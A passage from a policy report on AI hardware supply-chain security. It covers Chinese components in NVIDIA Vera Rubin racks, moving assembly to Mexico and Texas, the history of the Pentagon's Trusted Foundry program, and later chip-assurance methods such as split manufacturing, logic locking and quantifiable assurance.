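The 2% figure counts only finished equipment. When a server assembled in Juárez contains a Chinese circuit board, US import statistics record the whole machine as Mexican. Mainland China remains a larger supplier of goods overall to Mexico than Taiwan, and the Mexican electronics industry still depends on the mainland for components.

Chinese involvement is most obvious in circuit boards. Chinese companies are among the largest makers of the dense, many-layered boards that accelerators need, and Victory Giant, from Huizhou in southern China, became one of NVIDIA's main board suppliers in 2025. Each board also carries thousands of passive parts, mostly capacitors and resistors. The best capacitors come from Japanese and South Korean companies, but the leading ones, Murata and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, also have factories in mainland China, which a list of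 suppliers by nationality would miss. Lenovo, which sells complete Vera Rubin systems, has one of its headquarters in Beijing.

Chinese companies are strongest in optical transceivers. Two of these companies, Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, supply most of the high-speed transceivers in American data centers, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026). Stanciuc's *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (2026) reports that the research firm Counterpoint puts the Chinese share of world supply at nearly two thirds. Innolight's customers include NVIDIA and Google, and it earned 90% of its 2025 revenue outside China, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News*.

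In June 2026 the Pentagon put the transceiver maker Innolight on its list of Chinese military companies. The listing keeps Innolight's parts out of products that the US military uses but doesn't stop an AI lab from buying them. In August, Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026) reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was preparing to bar imports of new Chinese transceiver models, for fear that the makers could steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Counterpoint warned that under a ban American cloud companies would pay more and leave expensive accelerators underused. *중국산 광트랜시버, 美 규제서 제외…AI 데이터센터 업계 '안도'* (권, 2026) reported that the FCC's final equipment rules in September left transceivers out.

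The commission had moved faster on power inverters, which also go into the electricity supply of data centers. In July it announced a ban on imports of Chinese inverters (Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026)). Li's *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (2026) describes the commission's emerging framework, which covers not only the brand and the place of final assembly but also the chips, the firmware, the owner of the design and the place of production. The added details are much closer to what a security team needs to know, but few buyers could supply them today. For *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, an Oxford University cybersecurity center, asked 18 people from 13 organizations about their AI supply chains, and 78% had only a limited or partial view of them. The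 sample is tiny, and the question covered software as well as hardware.

### Which parts could do harm

The danger a part poses depends more on whether it runs firmware, which someone could alter, and whether the model's data passes through it than on whether it is Chinese. A Chinese transceiver, for example, offers an attacker much more than a Chinese steel rail does.

| Part | Companies a buyer could choose from | Runs firmware | Model data passes through |
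|---|---|---|---|
| GPU, CPU and switch chips | One (TSMC) | Yes | Yes |
| Stacked memory | Three | Little, but has logic circuits | Yes |
| Package substrates | A few | No | As electrical signals |
| Circuit boards | Many | No | As electrical signals |
| Optical transceivers | About ten large ones | Yes | Yes |
| Power shelves | Several | Yes | No |
| Cooling pumps and their controllers | Several | Yes | No |
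| Capacitors and resistors | Many | No | No |
| Rails, frames, hoses | Many | No | No |

A transceiver handles every bit that crosses its link and contains a small processor with its own firmware, but its maker would have trouble using it to steal a model. The module's only outside connection is the link it serves, so it would have to hide stolen data in the cluster's own traffic, and if the lab encrypts that traffic, the module can't read it. Cutting the link on command would be much simpler. If thousands of transceivers failed in the same minute, a training run would stop, though the lab would notice immediately. No such attack is publicly known.

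Power and cooling equipment presents a similar risk, since it never handles the weights but could shut down or damage a rack. The least harmful parts include rails, such as those from Nan Juen, a Taiwanese company that began shipping products for Vera Rubin racks in August 2026, according to *Nan Juen to ship Vera Rubin rails in August* (Lee, 2026). A buyer still has to confirm that even these parts are only what they appear to be. The Supermicro story alleged a chip small enough to pass for an ordinary passive part, and a circuit board without firmware could have a chip buried between its layers. Checking these parts is at least feasible, because an engineer can measure whether a capacitor does its one simple job, and an X-ray of a board will show an object that is missing from the drawings.

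The number of chips is a bigger obstacle than the number of rails. *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers* quotes an estimate that an AI server rack contains at least 4,500 chips, which make up as much as 95% of its value. If that estimate fits Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's count of 1,296 leaves out more than two thirds of the chips in the rack, and most buyers never learn who made the uncounted ones.

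### Google's and Amazon's accelerators

A lab that uses Google's TPU or Amazon's Trainium instead of NVIDIA's chips still depends on most of NVIDIA's suppliers. Google develops TPUs with the American chip company Broadcom, and Amazon designs Trainium at its subsidiary Annapurna Labs. TSMC makes the chips for both, and the stacked memory comes from the same three companies. The supply chains also overlap at the assembly stage. Lee (2026) reports in *Vera Rubin transition gap eases as ASIC, general servers rescue supply chain* that servers with custom chips for Google and Amazon helped keep Taiwan's server suppliers busy while they waited for Vera Rubin orders to grow.

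NVIDIA's chips and Google's TPUs have different designs, and different people can alter them. A corrupt engineer at NVIDIA has no access to the TPU, and Google controls its own boards and firmware more tightly than a company that buys finished racks can. But a lab that rents TPUs in Google's data centers has to rely on Google's assurances about all this, because it never handles the machines.

### What moving assembly to Mexico or Texas changes

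Moving work out of mainland China improves security. Since 2017 Chinese law has required companies and citizens to help the intelligence services when asked, and a factory manager in Suzhou would find it very hard to refuse. To get the same help in Juárez or Houston, a Chinese agency has to bribe, deceive or threaten someone, and each attempt could expose the operation.

But the server industry already has most of this benefit, as the fall in China's share to 2% suggests. The work now going to Mexico and Texas would otherwise mostly happen in Taiwan, where Chinese law doesn't apply either. Moving it from Taiwan therefore gains less, and how much depends on the destination. Investors in Mexico often complain of crime, corruption and weak courts, which also make a bribe more likely to work. In Texas the FBI can investigate a suspicious employee, and an American lab's own staff can be at the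 plant within a day.

A rack contains the same components wherever it is assembled. More than 95% of the inputs to computers and other electronics made in Mexico are imports, mainly from Asia, according to the bank UBS. Assembling a rack in Texas doesn't remove a Trojan or other flaw already in its GPUs or memory stacks. If an attacker were equally likely to target each of the 350 factories that help make Vera Rubin, moving one of them would remove less than 0.3% of the risk. A final assembly plant should count for much more than that, because its workers handle every tray and load the firmware.

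The company also brings its rack-testing software to new plants. A manufacturer wants a rack from Houston to pass the same checks as one from Taiwan, so it has good reason to write the test programs once and install them everywhere. An attacker who alters those programs at the parent company could make tampered boards pass in every plant at once, without recruiting anyone in Texas. In 2018, malware entered the chipmaker TSMC through a supplier's software, according to Plexal and GCSCC. It disrupted production, but there is no sign that it changed any chips.

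The parent companies also have business interests that the Chinese government can target. Foxconn employs hundreds of thousands of people on the mainland, and in October 2023 Chinese authorities opened tax and land-use investigations into its operations there, while its founder was running for president of Taiwan. Nobody has linked the investigations to equipment tampering, but they show that Beijing can pressure the company through factories that have nothing to do with AI servers. The executives who face that pressure also run the plants in Houston and Guadalajara.

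Relocation also adds journeys. Parts for Juárez come by sea to Los Angeles or Long Beach and reach Mexico in less than two days. Trucks then carry the finished racks, which can weigh more than two tonnes, back across the border. Each leg is another chance for someone to open a crate, so protection in transit matters more on longer routes.

Foxconn will soon do more of the work in one place. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA announced that Foxconn would build AI systems inside ready-made containers in Houston, with deliveries from early 2027, according to 财联社's *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元 预计2027年初交付* (2026). If Foxconn agreed, a lab could station its own inspectors there to compare boards with their drawings and watch the firmware being installed, but the GPUs would still arrive sealed in their packages.

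## The Trusted Foundry program: one vetted chip line, 2004 to 2015

An inspector at a server plant can compare a circuit board with its drawings but can't see inside a finished chip. The US Defense Department had this problem with the chips in its weapons, and in 2004 it decided to vet the factory instead of the product. It paid IBM to make military chips on a commercial production line in the United States, under the control of staff with security clearances. The arrangement lasted until 2015, when IBM, which was losing money on chipmaking, transferred its fabs to a company owned by an Abu Dhabi state fund.

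### From a government fab to IBM

The government first tried having its own fab. In 1990 the NSA opened its Special Processing Laboratory, run by the American chipmaker National Semiconductor, according to Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The laboratory had no commercial customers, so the government alone had to pay for each new generation of equipment. Glum's *Trusted Access to Microelectronics* (2024) reports that it eventually closed because it was obsolete and too expensive to upgrade.

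Buying from commercial fabs was also getting harder, because chip production was moving abroad. *High Performance Microchip Supply* (2005), a report from the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory group, projected that the world would have 59 fabs for the newest wafer size by the end of 2005, with 16 in the United States. Most of the 16 made only memory chips or processors. The board thought that one, or at most three, could make custom chips for the military. It attributed the move abroad more to foreign tax breaks and subsidies than to cheap labor, since manufacturing in China cost only about 10% less.

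A Senate text in the Congressional Record (2003) warned that the country would eventually lose its trusted sources of high-end chips. On October 10, 2003, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a trusted integrated circuit strategy. His memo set five goals: identifying facilities, identifying products, near-term solutions, research, and a healthy commercial chip industry.

The Defense Science Board approved of the IBM contract as a near-term solution but called such contracts "only a temporary measure", and wanted the government to do far more to keep chipmaking in the country. One member, Thomas Hartwick, dissented, arguing that the Pentagon should not try to overhaul a profitable industry. A decade later, the contract was still the Pentagon's entire strategy for obtaining the most advanced chips.

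### What the contract bought

The NSA set up the Trusted Access Program Office to manage the arrangement. According to Glum, IBM had two contracts, one for access to its production line and one for security services, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies split the cost.

Under the "take or pay" access contract, the government paid in advance for a fixed amount of work each year and lost whatever it didn't use. Within that amount, it could exchange prototype runs for production runs or licensed circuit blocks. IBM also promised two years' notice before retiring a manufacturing process, so that weapons programs could place a last order.

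Small orders are expensive mainly because of the masks. In 2005, a set of masks for a 90-nanometer chip (named for the size of its smallest features) cost more than $1 million, regardless of how many chips the customer ordered. The program therefore put several customers' designs on the same wafer, an approach DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed in 1981. If ten customers shared a $1 million set of masks, each would pay about $100,000.

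Under the contract, only the IBM employees needed to protect the product had to hold clearances, up to the level of Secret. A more automated plant needed fewer cleared employees. Design data traveled to the fab over secure lines.

### How a company became a trusted supplier

The original program was meant to protect only the steps under the foundry's control, as a diagram in the Defense Science Board study shows. The board thought that design and mask making were more attractive to an attacker than those steps, because the people who do this work handle the design data directly.

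The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency in California, extended the protection to other companies. It finalized its criteria in 2006 and began accrediting suppliers of design, mask making, fabrication, packaging and testing. It also accredits brokers, aggregators (which combine several customers' designs on one wafer) and companies that do further work on finished wafers.

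DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* requires a trusted source to maintain a chain of custody, meaning an unbroken record of who held the chips and the design data. The source must also prevent tampering, protect the chips from reverse engineering, and face no reasonable threat of a break in supply. *Building Mission Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* describes the evidence behind an accreditation.

The 2024 slides, from a panel of accredited companies, list cleared buildings and staff, a quality system, controlled records of every change to a design or process, a written custody plan, and internal and external audits.

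Suppose a contractor needs a custom chip for a radar. The program office decides that the chip is critical to the weapon. The contractor then hires an accredited design company, which limits access to the design files and records each change. An accredited mask maker receives the layout data and delivers the masks to an accredited foundry, which sends the finished wafers to accredited packaging and test companies. Both sides document each handover, so if 500 chips leave one company and 498 reach the next, someone must account for the missing two.

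For years contractors could often avoid all this. The advisers had recommended in 2005 that the Pentagon make trusted foundries compulsory for critical custom chips, but the general rule came only in November 2012. It requires covered weapons programs to use accredited suppliers for chips designed, made or tailored for a specific military use. Accreditation allowed a company to compete for orders but, as Blessing points out, didn't guarantee it any.

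The rule does not cover standard commercial chips, which make up much of what the military uses. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics* (2015), the Navy engineer Brett Hamilton testified that the Navy buys "racks and racks of circuit boards" containing such parts. The same system could contain a custom chip with a complete custody record and a commercial chip with none. An Nvidia GPU in a military computer would count as a commercial chip.

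### Costs, volumes and suppliers

OSD (2006), a budget document from the Office of the Secretary of Defense, shows $22.4 million for the program in fiscal 2005. OSD (2008) shows $41 million to $43 million a year from 2007 to 2009. The NSA also paid a share. By 2015 the government was paying contractors a total of about $65 million a year for trusted services, according to Pentagon officials' written answers to the House Armed Services Committee.

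According to the same answers, a chip measuring 3 by 4 millimeters could cost less than $290 in a prototype run of its own, or more than $3,300 on a shared wafer with a more advanced process. The officials said that a commercial customer with equally small orders would have paid about as much. Low volume, rather than security, seems to have made the chips expensive, although IBM's separate security contract makes the comparison look slightly better than it was.

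There is no public figure for how many chips the line produced. In 2005 the advisers estimated that the Defense Department created at least 50 to 60 new critical chip types a year. In 2015, 139 government programs were using the line, and 120 of them required its trusted services. The other 19 presumably used it for its technology or its small production runs.

The list of suppliers grew quickly. Marie Mak of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, counted 64 in August 2014 (Mak 2015, *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*). Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon engineering official, told the House Armed Services Committee in October 2015 that there were 72.

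| | 2004–2005 | 2014–2015 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted suppliers | 1 (IBM) | 64, then 72 | Mak; House Armed Services Committee |
| Trusted suppliers with fabs | 1 | 16, then 22 | Mak; House Armed Services Committee |
| Trusted suppliers with leading-edge fabs | 1 | 1 | Mak |
| Advanced commercial process | 90 nanometers | 14 nanometers | Defense Science Board; House Armed Services Committee |
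| Yearly spending | $22.4 million, without the NSA's share | About $65 million | OSD; House Armed Services Committee |
| Defense share of the chip market | 1–2% | Under 1% | Defense Science Board; House Armed Services Committee |

Baldwin described the 22 foundries as offering a full service similar to IBM's. Mak was less positive, reporting that industry officials had told GAO that contractors made little use of the other suppliers, mainly because those suppliers lacked IBM's technology. GAO counted anything at 90 nanometers or below as leading-edge, a generous definition by 2015, yet IBM was the only trusted supplier that met it.

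Many weapons didn't need such advanced chips. An incomplete survey of contractors around 2005 found that custom chips in the F-22 fighter, the M-1 tank and several other systems generally had features no smaller than 900 nanometers, a technology from the 1980s. The older suppliers could make these chips, but newer radars, encryption devices and intelligence systems depended on IBM.

### A customer too small to keep a fab open

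Military buyers bought 7% of the world's integrated circuits in the 1970s. By 2004 their share had fallen to 1.7%, or about $3.6 billion out of $214 billion, and custom chips accounted for perhaps a tenth of that $3.6 billion. An earlier Defense Science Board task force had described the Pentagon's purchases as "relatively insignificant" to the industry.

A leading-edge fab has to run day and night to pay for itself. Andre Gudger, the Pentagon official in charge of industrial policy, testified in 2015 that bringing one up to date cost $5 billion to $10 billion. The government spent $65 million a year on all trusted services, and at that rate it would have needed 77 years to cover the lower figure. Gudger also said that IBM expected to lose $750 million a year if it stayed in the business, more than eleven times what the government was paying all trusted suppliers combined.

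Building a government fab was not a practical alternative. Officials estimated that setting up a domestic line for 45- to 65-nanometer chips, already several generations old, would cost $500 million to $2 billion. A later task force rejected a Pentagon-owned foundry because of its cost, according to Circuits Assembly's *DoD Task Force Says No to Trusted Foundry*.

NVIDIA expected to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in one quarter, about 300 times what the government spent on trusted services in a year. If NVIDIA asked its foundry for cleared staff or outside audits, the foundry would have a strong reason to take the request seriously. A lab that buys the finished racks has much less influence because it isn't the foundry's customer.

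### IBM leaves

In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip fabs to GlobalFoundries, which it paid to take them. The deal closed in July 2015. One congressman pointed out that the trade press had carried rumors of a sale for at least three years, but Gudger said he first heard of the deal when the companies announced it.

The contract ran for one year at a time, with ten yearly options, so it could not make IBM stay. When Representative Jackie Speier learned this, she said, "Oh, that is really smart, isn't it?" Baldwin explained that IBM had been the only bidder in an open competition and that these were the terms it would accept. Gudger added that the government had no legal way to make a company continue a business that loses money.

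The government moved the contract to an American subsidiary of GlobalFoundries. A proxy board of approved US citizens supervised the subsidiary, Glum reports, and DMEA gave it an interim accreditation. Many of the same people still worked in the same buildings, and a unit of IBM continued to oversee security, so the risk that someone inside the fab would alter a chip had probably changed little. But a foreign owner now decided whether to keep the line, and although a proxy board can block that owner's access to secret designs, it cannot force the owner to invest.

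Officials disagreed about how serious this was. Gudger told the committee that losing access to the line would cost the department more than $1 billion, while the later written answers put the cost in the hundreds of millions. The department said it had secured access until June 2017, but Mak testified that GAO was "not convinced" access would last even another year. In November 2015 the Pentagon told its programs to plan for lifetime purchases, which means buying all the chips a weapon will ever need while someone still makes them.

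With the sale, the Pentagon lost its only American-owned trusted source of leading-edge chips. Intel also made advanced chips in the United States, but it had never joined the program. SLDinfo's *DoD, NSA and Dependency on Foreign Microelectronics* (2016) described the sale as the loss of the last American-owned source of trusted chips, which is too broad because many accredited companies still made older types.

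Mak criticized the department for addressing tampering and the leaking of secrets while ignoring its dependence on one supplier. The 2005 advisers had already mentioned the dangers of a single source and plans to look for others, and GAO had warned in 2008 that single suppliers were becoming more common throughout the defense industry. The department began to assess alternatives only after IBM's announcement. GAO's report on trusted chips appeared in April 2015, also after the announcement.

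An earlier search might have succeeded, because the department would have had more foundries to choose from. By Baldwin's count, the number of major leading-edge foundries fell from about ten to about four in the decade before the sale. But it is unclear whether any of the others would have accepted the Pentagon's small orders and security rules.

### What "trusted" certified

DMEA defines trust as confidence that comes from "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" behind a chip. Accreditation therefore meant that the government had checked the company, its staff and its procedures, not that anyone had compared a particular chip with its design and found nothing extra.

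This was deliberate. The Defense Science Board wrote in 2005 that "Trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication," and it considered neither electrical testing nor reverse engineering reliable enough to find a hidden change. Randy Goodall, from the chip industry consortium SEMATECH, had told the advisers that probably nobody could verify a finished chip without destroying it, and asked how the cost of trying would compare with the cost of a small fab.

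The problem had grown by 2015, when Hamilton told the House Armed Services Committee that the largest commercial chip had 20 billion transistors. A Trojan of 1,000 transistors, the size Speier had mentioned, would be one part in 20 million. Military laboratories examined some chips, but Hamilton said the department used far too many to "test our way out of this problem".

A vetted process also doesn't protect against a Trojan that was already in the design files when the first accredited company opened them. Clearances don't rule out insider threats either. Edward Snowden held a Top Secret clearance, a level above the one the IBM contract required.

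Glum stresses that in more than 15 years nobody has found a malicious part from an accredited supplier. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the public record doesn't show how many of the parts anyone examined closely enough to find a Trojan. It also doesn't show that the program stopped an attack. Cohen (2007) told a House committee that the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, had identified "plausible instances" of threats to chip integrity, but could not describe them in public.

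### The case for the program

The program's defenders can reply that a vetted process still makes an attack much harder. To alter an IBM-made chip, an intelligence service had to recruit someone inside an American plant with cleared staff, audits and custody records, while in an unvetted foreign fab it might only need a cooperative manager. Glum also argues that approving suppliers in advance spares weapons programs a later part-by-part review that could delay them by years.

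Secrecy is a stronger argument for the program, because inspecting a finished chip can't keep its design secret. A chip's layout can reveal how a radar works or how a device protects its keys, and an untrusted foundry would have that layout before the buyer had anything to test. The program let the military use a modern commercial line for designs classified up to Secret.

The program also helped with supply. Weapons stay in service for decades, but chipmakers drop old processes as soon as commercial demand fades. IBM's two-year warnings and the shared wafers let the military get small numbers of chips that a commercial foundry might have refused to make. DMEA also helped arrange replacements for chips no longer in production. The sale showed that this protection was limited at the leading edge, but most military chips were older types, and by 2024 the list of accredited suppliers had grown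 to 81.

These benefits matter less to an AI lab. A lab that buys GPUs has no secret chip design to protect, unlike Google and Amazon. It also replaces its accelerators after a few years instead of maintaining them for thirty. The lab would mainly want such a program to ensure the integrity of its chips, but the program would provide a well-supervised factory and no direct evidence about the chips in the lab's racks.

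## After IBM, the Pentagon tries to buy from fabs it does not control

By 2017 the Pentagon's only trusted source of advanced chips, a line GlobalFoundries had taken over from IBM, could make nothing finer than 32 nanometers, according to *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* (Merritt, 2017). Phones with 10-nanometer processors were already on sale. (For modern processes these numbers are generation names rather than measurements, and a lower number means denser and more efficient circuits.) The Defense Department was working on techniques that would let any foundry make classified chips. It expected to be using several leading-edge fabs by 2019 if the techniques worked.

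The Air Force ran into the 32-nanometer limit with a new jam-resistant GPS receiver. No accredited supplier had a process good enough for the receiver's main chip, and the department refused requests to waive the rule. Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, reports that the program spent more than two years getting access to a commercial line. Coleman was the Air Force's chief scientist and led a panel of 27 experts.

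In May 2020 Mark Lewis, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering for modernization, said that buying custom chips through trusted foundries had failed, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024). Only 2% of the department's chips came from trusted suppliers. Lewis announced a "zero trust" approach, as DefenceTalk's *US Defense Adopts 'Zero Trust' Approach to Buying Microelectronics* (2020) called it. Under this approach, the buyer assumes that any supplier may be compromised and looks for evidence about the chip.

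### Split manufacturing

A chip's transistors sit beneath a stack of metal wiring layers. In split manufacturing, an advanced fab that the buyer does not trust makes the transistors and the lowest wiring layers, and a trusted fab adds the upper layers. The trusted fab can be an older one because the upper wires are much thicker. Split manufacturing makes a Trojan harder to place, since an attacker at the first fab sees thousands of similar gates and cannot tell which handles, say, an encryption key. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began funding the idea in 2011.

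If four wires of a small circuit run through the upper layers, the first fab sees four gate outputs that lead nowhere and four gate inputs that nothing feeds. It could pair them in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, only one of which is right. With 20 hidden wires, there are about 2.4 billion billion possible pairings.

But design software puts connected gates close together, because short wires are faster and use less power. If each loose output in the example has one loose input right beside it and three far away, the attacker can join the nearest pairs and will probably get all four right. Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri, in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?* (2013), used this principle in an attack that recovered 96% of the missing connections in their test circuits. Later attacks also used the direction each cut wire was heading and discarded pairings that would overload a gate.

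Rajendran and colleagues proposed rearranging some connections so that the nearest neighbor is often the wrong one. Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues went further in *Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing for Obfuscation* (2013), hiding enough wires to make every gate look the same to the first fab as at least k − 1 others. If k is 10, an attacker who picks one gate has at most a 10% chance of hitting the intended one. An attacker with enough free silicon could still alter all ten, and the protection makes the wires longer and the chip slower. That is a poor trade for an accelerator, which customers buy for its speed. The trusted fab would also have to align its wiring with wafers from another company's process, and if the finished chips failed, the two fabs might well dispute who was at fault.

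### Logic locking

With logic locking, one fab makes the whole chip without fully knowing its function. The designer adds gates that depend on a secret key, and a trusted company loads the key into the chip's memory after manufacturing. For example, a gate can pass a wire's signal unchanged if its key bit is 0 and flip it if the bit is 1. Designers reverse some of these gates so that the correct key is not all zeros.

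An attacker who has both the locked design and a working chip can find the key quickly. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, and is locked with one flipping gate on each input and one on the output. There are eight possible keys, and the correct one is 000. The attacker feeds 1 and 1 into a working chip, which outputs 1. Only four of the keys would give that output. Feeding in 0 and 0 narrows these to two, and feeding in 0 and 1 leaves only the correct key.

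If every test halved the number of remaining keys, a 128-bit key would need only 128 tests. The attacker uses a SAT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions, to find inputs for which the remaining keys produce different outputs. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Encryption Algorithms* (2015), Subramanyan, Ray and Malik used this method to unlock 418 of 441 circuits, covering six locking schemes. Designers responded with schemes in which each test rules out only about one key. But a chip locked this way gives the right answer almost all the time even with the wrong key, and an attacker can sometimes recognize the extra circuitry and remove it.

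*TroLLoc* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses locking specifically against Trojans. The researchers reason that an attacker at the fab has no working chip to test, because nobody has made one yet. The attacker can still study the locked design, for example with MuxLink, a machine-learning attack that learns what normal connections look like in the unlocked parts of a chip and then guesses which connections in the locked parts are real. Free space on the silicon is another weakness, since one published Trojan needs only about 20 of the small slots that hold standard cells. *TroLLoc* therefore combines locking with a layout that leaves little room for a Trojan. The resulting designs resisted MuxLink and similar attacks, as well as attempts to insert Trojans into circuits from two research contests.

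The assumption that no working chip exists is reasonable for the first production run. It is weaker when a fab makes the same accelerator for two years, because an attacker could buy an early unit, work out the key and then alter a later set of masks. Locking also does little against a Trojan that only disables the chip, because designing one requires much less knowledge of what the circuits do. The trade association NDIA concluded in *Zero Trust for Hardware Supply Chains* (2021) that none of these techniques fully protected against design theft, which researchers mainly developed them to prevent. An AI lab that buys finished GPUs can't use either technique, because both require changes to the design.

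### Quantifiable assurance

The Pentagon's main replacement for the trusted site was "quantifiable assurance", which means collecting evidence at each step of design and production. Modern fabs already measure their wafers constantly to catch defects, and the department wanted independent reviewers to search the same data for signs of tampering. Coleman lists several things they would check:

- whether the layout makes it hard to insert a Trojan, or would reveal one
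- whether a batch of wafers was delayed without explanation
- whether the fab treated the military batch differently from others
- whether it made more chips than the customer ordered

Suppose batches normally wait two hours between two production steps, and a batch of military chips waits eleven. A broken machine may have caused the delay, but it also gave someone time to tamper with the wafers, so the reviewers ask for an explanation. But the fab supplies the evidence, and an attacker who controls its computers might be able to alter both the batch and its records.

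A pilot project called RAMP tried the method on three military chips, two from BAE and one from Raytheon. Intel made two of them on its 16-nanometer-class process, and GlobalFoundries made the third on its 12-nanometer process. Design began in November 2021, and the fabs finished the wafers in May 2023. The companies were already recording nearly everything the reviewers wanted, except the country of origin. When reviewing the design data, the reviewers found inconsistencies and vulnerabilities that nobody had noticed.

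The pilot used only the lowest of three planned assurance levels and left out packaging. The department had assigned the equivalent of about four full-time people to its pilot programs. Companies delivered the data in different formats, and reviewers had to check much of it by hand. Licensing was a bigger obstacle, because a chip contains circuit blocks from outside firms that restrict who may see them, and some makers of design software require a confidentiality agreement before anyone can read their tools' output. In the GPS program, missing blocks limited the reviewers' ability to rebuild the design and check it independently.

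Coleman concluded that assurance cannot be measured, only judged from evidence, and called the program's name a misnomer. The department, however, had told its inspector general that it could not plan a transition until someone had "proven" the new method at least as protective as the old one. A congressional committee objected that nobody can prove any security model in this way. The objection was fair, because nobody had proved the Trusted Foundry model either. According to Coleman, that model assumes, without verification, that good commercial practice keeps chips sound.

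The panel also thought the Pentagon had been protecting the wrong steps. It rated the risk of tampering as high in design, packaging, testing and configuration, but medium to low in mask making and wafer production, where it thought undetected changes would be extremely difficult to make. These ratings are expert judgments, not test results, and some of the experts came from the chip industry. But the ratings are consistent with the public record, in which every well-documented state operation took an easier route than the fab.

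### Objections from suppliers and contractors

NDIA represents defense companies, and its 2021 paper had two GlobalFoundries employees among its main authors. GlobalFoundries had an obvious interest in keeping accreditation valuable, but the paper's objections are still serious. Nobody knew what the new method would cost or how well it would work, and many assurance methods put the burden on designers and customers instead of fabs. A software company can often repair a compromised program within days, but the owner of compromised chips has to destroy them. Accredited suppliers can also promise by contract to keep making a chip, which monitoring a fab can't guarantee.

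Chesebrough (2022), who did outreach for the accredited program as a contractor, argued in *Building Hardware Assurance with Trusted Suppliers* for using clearances and production data together, and Coleman's panel agreed. Clearances can keep a classified design secret, which production data cannot do, and the data can reveal a problem that a cleared employee caused. The panel did not believe the available estimates of the cost of adding classified handling to a commercial line, which ranged from $200 million to $5 billion.

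The Department of Defense missed a January 2021 legal deadline for setting standards, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense’s Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022). The NSA declined to help lead the work because it could not expand its capacity in time.

*Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics*, a June 2025 Department of Defense policy instruction, settled the dispute by keeping both approaches. Military buyers must get custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available. Otherwise they may rely on "evidence-based assurance" or another risk-based method that the head of their organization approves. The instruction counts the use of an accredited supplier as one piece of evidence, alongside test results and a chip's security features. It sets no minimum score and no longer uses the word "quantifiable".

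### Malta, Intel and Arizona

While this argument went on, the department also tried to get access to better fabs. In March 2023 it accredited GlobalFoundries' plant in Malta, New York, including its 12-nanometer process, the most advanced that any accredited supplier offers. Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries* also reports a $117 million agreement in 2022 to supply older, 45-nanometer chips. Another contract with GlobalFoundries is worth $3.1 billion over ten years, according to the National Academies.

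GlobalFoundries stopped developing more advanced processes in 2018, so the department cannot get them from the Malta fab. In 2023 the department had no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometers.

The Pentagon turned to Intel for advanced chips. A program called RAMP-C gives defense companies and commercial customers early access to Intel's 18A process, which competes with TSMC's most advanced ones. Boeing and Northrop Grumman joined in 2023 to develop test chips. Nvidia, Qualcomm, IBM and Microsoft had already made arrangements to take part. A test chip shows whether a design works on the process, but it does not commit the customer to production.

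Secure Enclave, a separate program, pays Intel to make leading-edge chips for the US government. In September 2024 Intel won up to $3 billion for it under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking. The public announcements include little detail about the security rules, so it is hard to tell whether Secure Enclave resembles the old IBM arrangement or relies more on production data.

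In August 2025 the government turned its support for Intel into a 9.9% stake, using $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave to buy 433.3 million shares. Intel still had to deliver the secure chips. The stake came with no board seat and no right to inspect wafers, but it gives the government a financial interest in keeping Intel's fabs open. It had no such interest in IBM's fabs when IBM left the business.

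In 2022, the United States had none of the world's production capacity below 10 nanometers, according to the National Academies. Intel announced in October 2025 that its newest Arizona fab was fully operational, and laptops with 18A processors went on sale in January 2026. TSMC was already making 4-nanometer chips nearby and, as of early 2026, planned to start 3-nanometer production there in the second half of 2027.

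| Fab | Process | Pentagon's involvement | Nvidia accelerators of that generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries, New York | 12 nm | Accredited in 2023 | V100 (2017), made by TSMC |
| TSMC, Arizona | 4 nm | None comparable | Blackwell |
| Intel, Arizona | 18A | RAMP-C and Secure Enclave | None announced |
| TSMC, Taiwan | 3 nm | None comparable | Vera Rubin |

### Could these fabs supply AI accelerators?

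The accredited line in Malta is far too old for a competitive AI cluster. Nvidia's V100, from the same process generation, has 21 billion transistors, while a Blackwell GPU has 208 billion. A lab that built its cluster from V100-class chips would need many times as many chips, more power and more network equipment, and would soon fall behind its competitors. According to the National Academies, as long as foreign companies lead in chipmaking, the Pentagon can't get chips that are both trusted and the most advanced available.

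Intel's 18A process is good enough for a modern accelerator. Intel has advanced packaging plants in the United States, including one in New Mexico, so the processor could stay in the country until it was ready for its memory. The memory would still come from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. No defense program has created a trusted source of the stacked memory that accelerators use, and SK Hynix's planned packaging plant in Indiana was not due to start production until 2028.

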